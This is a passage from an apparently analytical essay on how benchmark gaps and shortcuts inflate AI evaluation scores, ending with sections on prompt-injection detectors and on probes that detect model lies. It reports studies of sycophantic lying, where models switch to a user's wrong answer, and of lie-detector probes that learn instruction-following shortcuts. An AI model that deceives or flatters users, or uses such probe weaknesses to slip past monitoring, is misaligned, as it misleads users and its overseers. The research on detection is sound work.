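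Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs that learned to detect chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. Suppose we test several such models at a second hospital where most patients with collapsed lungs also have tubes. The models that rely most on tubes could rank highest at both hospitals, and scores at the two hospitals would be strongly correlated. The problem would show up only in tests on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

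This is a good reason not to infer from a straight line that shortcuts are harmless, but it doesn't show that harmful changes are common. Several of Miller and colleagues' test sets came from real changes of time and place, and the random split's ranking will probably hold in deployments that resemble those. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend choosing benchmarks where scores don't fall on a line. That makes sense for testing resistance to shortcuts, but it would exaggerate how often rankings fail in general.

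### When should the order hold?

The two error rates in the overstatement formula also determine when a ranking reverses. Suppose model A's error rate is lower than model B's by a outside the gap, but higher by b inside it. If the gap makes up a share g of the test cases, A's overall lead is

(1 − g) × a − g × b

and A is ahead as long as g is less than a / (a + b). A random split therefore gives the wrong order when the gap's share of the dataset is below this threshold and its share of the target is above it. For the key-word rule and its rival, a is 5 points and b is 95, which gives the 5% threshold found earlier.

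| B's lead inside the gap | Threshold if A leads by 1 point outside | Threshold if A leads by 5 points outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 50% | 83% |
| 4 points | 20% | 56% |
| 19 points | 5% | 21% |
| 95 points | 1% | 5% |

If model A beats model B both inside and outside the gap, it ranks higher whatever share of the new data falls in the gap. We would expect this when the missing cases are harder versions of familiar ones, as in Recht and colleagues' model of difficulty, or when all the models rely on the same shortcut to the same extent. In the second case, the order can be right even if the scores are badly inflated. Most of the models that produced the straight lines were trained on the same data by ordinary methods, and they differed widely in accuracy, both of which favoured a stable order.

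Model rankings are least likely to hold on new data when the top model leads because it relies on a shortcut more than its rivals do, or when its lead is small. The part-of-speech tagger that trailed slightly on new text had led by only one point on a random split.

Models can differ a lot in how much they rely on the same shortcut. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (Li, 2023) reports that ImageNet models use watermarks to identify cardboard boxes. Adding a transparent watermark to every test image lowered the models' accuracy by 10.7 points on average, but lowered ResNet-50's by 26.7 points, from 76.1% to 49.4%. A hypothetical model that scored one point below ResNet-50 on ordinary images and lost the average 10.7 points to watermarks would score 15 points higher than ResNet-50 on watermarked images. It would be the better choice if watermarked images made up more than about 6% of the target data.

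## Does the argument apply to large pretrained models?

The argument so far concerns a model trained on one part of a dataset and tested on the rest. Large language models are usually tested differently. Companies train them on a vast amount of text, and evaluators then count how many of a benchmark's questions they answer correctly. Many of these benchmarks have no training set.

Part of the argument still applies to large pretrained models. A benchmark's questions still come from some collection process, and the score doesn't measure performance on cases that the process left out. The formula for the overstatement, (q − p)(e_in − e_out), has no term for training. But we can no longer assume that the model's training examples have the same gap as the benchmark, which was the main reason to expect it to do much worse inside the gap. A pretrained model has learned from other text, which may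 well include the missing cases. For example, the web has plenty of text about cats, even though SNLI has hardly any entailed sentences about them.

How much of the argument applies therefore depends on where the training data came from.

| Situation | Does the training data share the test's gaps? |
|---|---|
| A pretrained model answers a benchmark directly | Not necessarily |
| Someone fine-tunes a model on data made in the same way as the test | Yes |
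| Someone trains a small classifier on a model's outputs or internal activity, then tests it on a random split | Yes |

The original argument applies in full to fine-tuning on matching data and to small classifiers. Direct answering is harder to judge.

### What a pretrained model can exploit

A pretrained model can still benefit from a benchmark's gaps if what it already knows happens to answer the questions collected. For example, it can guess the size of a dishwasher in a video unless the collectors included some unusually large or small ones. Brown and colleagues found that text-only scores rose with the size of the language model on MMMU, the benchmark of academic questions, but stayed flat on VSI-Bench. The rise on MMMU is what we would expect if such knowledge were responsible.

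Answer options can also give hints. If question writers take more care over the right option than the wrong ones, the right option may often be longer or more carefully qualified. A model that has read thousands of exams could have learned to prefer such options without seeing this benchmark. The gap is then a lack of questions in which the careful-sounding option is wrong.

### Contamination

Contamination, where the test questions themselves were in the training data, is a different problem. In the earlier decomposition of the error, it affects the same bracket as sampling error, E_D(f) − Ê(f). The model is no longer independent of the test, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply and the measured error can be far below the dataset error. A gap affects the other bracket, E_T(f) − E_D(f), so testing on new questions written in the same way would fix contamination but leave the gap.

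*From Small to Large* (2026) looked for contamination by checking which medical exam questions twelve models could reconstruct. On multiple-choice questions, every model was more accurate on those it could reconstruct, by 7.4 percentage points on average. Memorisation is the obvious explanation, although questions with conventional wording might be both easier to reconstruct and easier to answer. The study also compared a larger and a smaller model from each of six providers. The larger model could reconstruct a smaller share of the questions that only it got right than of all questions, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain its lead.

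### Rewording the questions

Rewording a question can reveal that a model has memorised it. Rewording also tests for a narrow kind of gap, because a benchmark normally includes only one wording of each question and users will use others.

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, five times each, leaving the answer options unchanged. They then tested 34 models on the original and reworded questions. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six versions of a question 70% to 85% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 28 models did worse on the reworded questions, five did about the same and one did better. Across all models and benchmarks, accuracy averaged about 59% on the original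 questions and 54% on the reworded ones, though the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

Some of this drop may come from faulty rewording. Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked the new versions by hand, and they had instructed the language model to complete any sentence fragments. Each question in HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, is an unfinished passage, and the test-taker must choose its ending. If the rewording finishes the sentence, the right ending may no longer fit.

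The models' order hardly changed. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation with a maximum of 1, was above 0.9 on every benchmark.

*PersistBench* (2026) found smaller effects in newer models. Part of this benchmark tests whether a model brings up stored information about a user where it doesn't belong. Rewording 50 items changed Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate from 36% to 34% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68% to 76%, the latter a difference of four items. These models evidently weren't reacting to particular phrases. But rewording keeps the content of each question, so it can't test how a model would do in situations the benchmark leaves out.

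### Regenerating the questions

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) changes the content as well. It starts with 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics and 12 questions about each, and replaces the names, numbers and dates with invented ones to make ten versions of each text. Rules keep the versions coherent, so that, for instance, the injured and the dead still add up to the total number of casualties. A language model drafted the material, and 15 people spent about 200 hours correcting it.

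All nine models tested scored lower, by 6.5 to 8.1 points, on reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details. Across all questions, the accuracy of the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, so its error rate rose from 4.33% to 7.70%. The gap in the original texts is that none of them is about an unfamiliar topic. If half the texts in the target distribution were unfamiliar, the formula would give an overstatement for this model of 0.5 × (7.70 − 4.33), or about 1.7 points.

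The models were not simply reproducing the real answers. When they got a reasoning question about an invented text wrong, their answer matched the one for the original text only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Familiarity seems to help less directly, in a way Tighidet and colleagues have not identified. Accuracy was lowest when the researchers replaced only about half the details, perhaps because the remaining real names led the models to draw on facts that contradicted the text.

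*RepoReasoner* (2026) made a similar change to a test in which models predict the output of code, keeping the logic of each problem but changing the inputs and outputs. All seven models scored 3.0 to 8.8 points lower on their first attempt. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, fell from 69.1% to 65.0%. *RepoReasoner* attributes the falls to memorisation, but they would also occur if the original problems mostly used typical values that are easier to guess. As in *MemoReason*, only one pair of models swapped places in the ranking.

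A drop in accuracy can also come from mistakes in the new reference answers. In *RePro*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) checked three earlier methods for rewriting problems from MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. The reference answers were right for only 80% to 87% of the rewritten problems, so a model that solved every problem would be marked wrong on 13% to 20% of them.

Zhou and colleagues instead kept a rewritten problem only if a computer could verify a proof of its answer. Many small models still did worse on these problems. Qwen2-1.5B, for example, lost 21.1 points on the easiest level. Other models improved, often because the new wording was clearer. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about leading systems. The method also introduced its own gap, because it produced a verified version of only 59% of the MATH problems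 and succeeded less often on harder ones.

### Matched, balanced and reversed tests

Fine-tuning brings back the original problem, as Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) show in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* with two tasks and six open models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters.

In the first task, a model reads a mathematics problem with a proposed solution and decides whether the solution is correct. Each example also includes an added sentence in which the user calls the solution correct, calls it incorrect or is unsure. In the training data, the user called 95% of the wrong solutions incorrect, but only 5% of the right ones. In the second task, the model reads a short biography and decides whether the person is an attorney or a paralegal. In the training data, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women.

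They then built three tests from the same 2,600 solutions and three from the same 582 biographies:

- In the matched test, the shortcut works as often as in training, as it would on a random split.
- In the balanced test, the user's opinion or the person's gender gives no information about the answer.
- In the reversed test, the association is the opposite of the one in training.

The table gives the average AUC of the six models. An AUC near 0 means the model puts almost every pair of examples in the wrong order.

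| Task | Training | Matched | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading solutions | fine-tuned with the shortcut | 0.964 | 0.583 | 0.077 |
| Grading solutions | fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.791 |
| Grading solutions | no fine-tuning | 0.948 | 0.549 | 0.113 |
| Attorney or paralegal | fine-tuned with the shortcut | 0.992 | 0.793 | 0.378 |
| Attorney or paralegal | fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.956 | 0.950 | 0.945 |
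| Attorney or paralegal | no fine-tuning | 0.814 | 0.789 | 0.762 |

On both tasks, a developer who relied on the matched test would choose the models trained with the shortcut, although those trained on balanced data are much better once the shortcut stops working. On the grading task, a rule that ignores the mathematics and rejects a solution only when the user calls it incorrect would be right on 95% of the matched test, 50% of the balanced test and 5% of the reversed test. The models fine-tuned with the shortcut were right on 6.4% of the reversed test, so they had learned almost exactly this rule.

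Broad pretraining did not protect the models from the shortcut, even though the skewed fine-tuning data included some counterexamples. A weaker shortcut did less damage. When the user called 75% of the wrong solutions and 25% of the right ones incorrect in training, the AUC on the corresponding reversed test was 0.585.

The models without fine-tuning also relied heavily on the user's opinion. They must have learned to do this in their original training, and it would raise their scores on a benchmark in which users are usually right. Their answers about occupations, by contrast, depended only a little on gender.

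Matton and colleagues reduce the problem without retraining by giving the model each example with every possible opinion and averaging its answers. For the models fine-tuned with the shortcut, this gives an AUC of 0.676 on all three grading tests. The matched score gets much worse, as expected, because the shortcut was useful on that test. The method works only if someone already knows what the shortcut is.

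### Filters for harmful prompts

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a particular property from these activations. Even if the model was trained on much of the web, the probe learns from its own labelled dataset and can pick up any shortcut in it.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to recognise malicious prompts, including requests for harmful information and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material such as emails to take control of an AI agent). The data came from 18 public datasets with about 105,000 examples. Fomin merged two of the datasets, then compared ordinary random folds with holding out one whole dataset at a time.

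| Language model | AUC, random folds | AUC, whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Random folds put Llama last, by a tiny margin, but on unfamiliar datasets it was far ahead of both Qwen models.

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can often get the label right by recognising the source, as classifiers could with Reuters articles in the ISOT collection. A separate classifier identified the source from Llama's activations 89% of the time. Source recognition can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. The official test sets of individual datasets had the same weakness as random folds. On one, accuracy was 94.5% when the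 probe had trained on other examples from the same dataset and 69.1% when it had not. On another, the gap was smaller, at 97.9% and 96.7%.

Fomin is cautious about the cause of the fall. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and none of seven standard remedies closed the gap. Like any non-random split, holding out a dataset also removes examples that the probe may need. The AUC in the right-hand column could also exaggerate the fall, because it combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, and those scores may not be on the same scale.

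*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports an even larger difference for a fine-tuned language model. The detector classified every example correctly in a random test split, but only 75.5% in a test made up mostly of three attack types withheld from training. Near-duplicates probably raised the score on the random split, where 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

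A random split is probably the wrong test for a security filter, because attackers have an incentive to look for gaps in the filter and can change their methods once it blocks the old ones. Even holding out whole datasets may be too lenient, since nobody wrote those datasets to defeat this filter.

### Detectors of false and deceptive statements

Researchers also train probes to detect when a language model is lying. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement, including statements about the world and about fictional universes. In random five-fold tests on the kind of statement they were trained on, the probes had AUCs above 0.95. They also transferred well between kinds.

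The probes failed on what the researchers call sycophantic lying, with an AUC of about 0.55, close to chance. Ying and colleagues asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after the user had claimed expertise and given an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each of them, so the activations contained the necessary information, but the probes trained on narrower sets had not learned to use it.

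von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the shortcuts behind such failures. Many training sets for lie detectors tell the model to be honest in some examples and deceptive in others, so a probe may learn to recognise the instruction. The researchers had models play characters such as a flat-earther and collected their false answers, along with true answers that the models gave as ordinary assistants. Most earlier probes told these apart well. The researchers then placed both kinds of answer after the flat-earther's instructions. One probe's AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.328, although two others barely changed.

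In another test, the correct answer broke an instruction and the wrong one followed it. For example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, which suggests they had learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions more than whether it was true. The remaining probe failed other tests.

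A new probe, whose training data included questions where the instructions demanded a wrong answer, scored 1.0 on this test and 0.976 on the characters' answers. The researchers chose the training data to break the link between correct answers and instructed ones, so the perfect score is unsurprising, and the second result is better evidence that the counterexamples helped. But on a different language model, one of the earlier probes scored almost perfectly on all three tests for suspected shortcuts and only 0.171 on the characters' answers, so other shortcuts probably remain.

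Whether these results count as failures depends on what the probe is meant to detect. von Klinski and colleagues call a statement a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant, even when the statement suits the character. Someone who wanted to know what the character believes would want a different probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains that if the model always gives the answer its instructions prescribe, a probe trained on that data can't distinguish truth from the prescribed answer. Testing on more data of the same kind won't reveal which one the probe learned, so the test set needs cases where the two differ.

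### Has broad pretraining closed the old gaps?

Large-scale pretraining has closed some of the gaps. In 2023, one model already scored within 0.3 points of its ordinary score on the edited IMDb reviews. In Matton and colleagues' results on occupations, the models relied only slightly on gender until they were fine-tuned on skewed data. The compression account would predict this, because a vast collection of text can contain enough counterexamples to make a more complex rule worthwhile. Among the larger models that Lunardi and colleagues tested, those with higher accuracy also gave more consistent answers to reworded questions.

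Other evidence is less encouraging. o3-mini was consistent on fewer than half of CondaQA's sets of questions about negation, though newer models may do much better. But models' tendency to agree with the user shows that their original training can also teach them shortcuts that a benchmark misses.

Pretraining may have lowered e_in, the error inside the gap, but a benchmark with no cases from the gap can't show whether it has. When tests added such cases, the results were fairly reassuring for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on unfamiliar topics. They were not reassuring for the six open models, whose grading was little better than guessing once the user's opinion stopped being informative.
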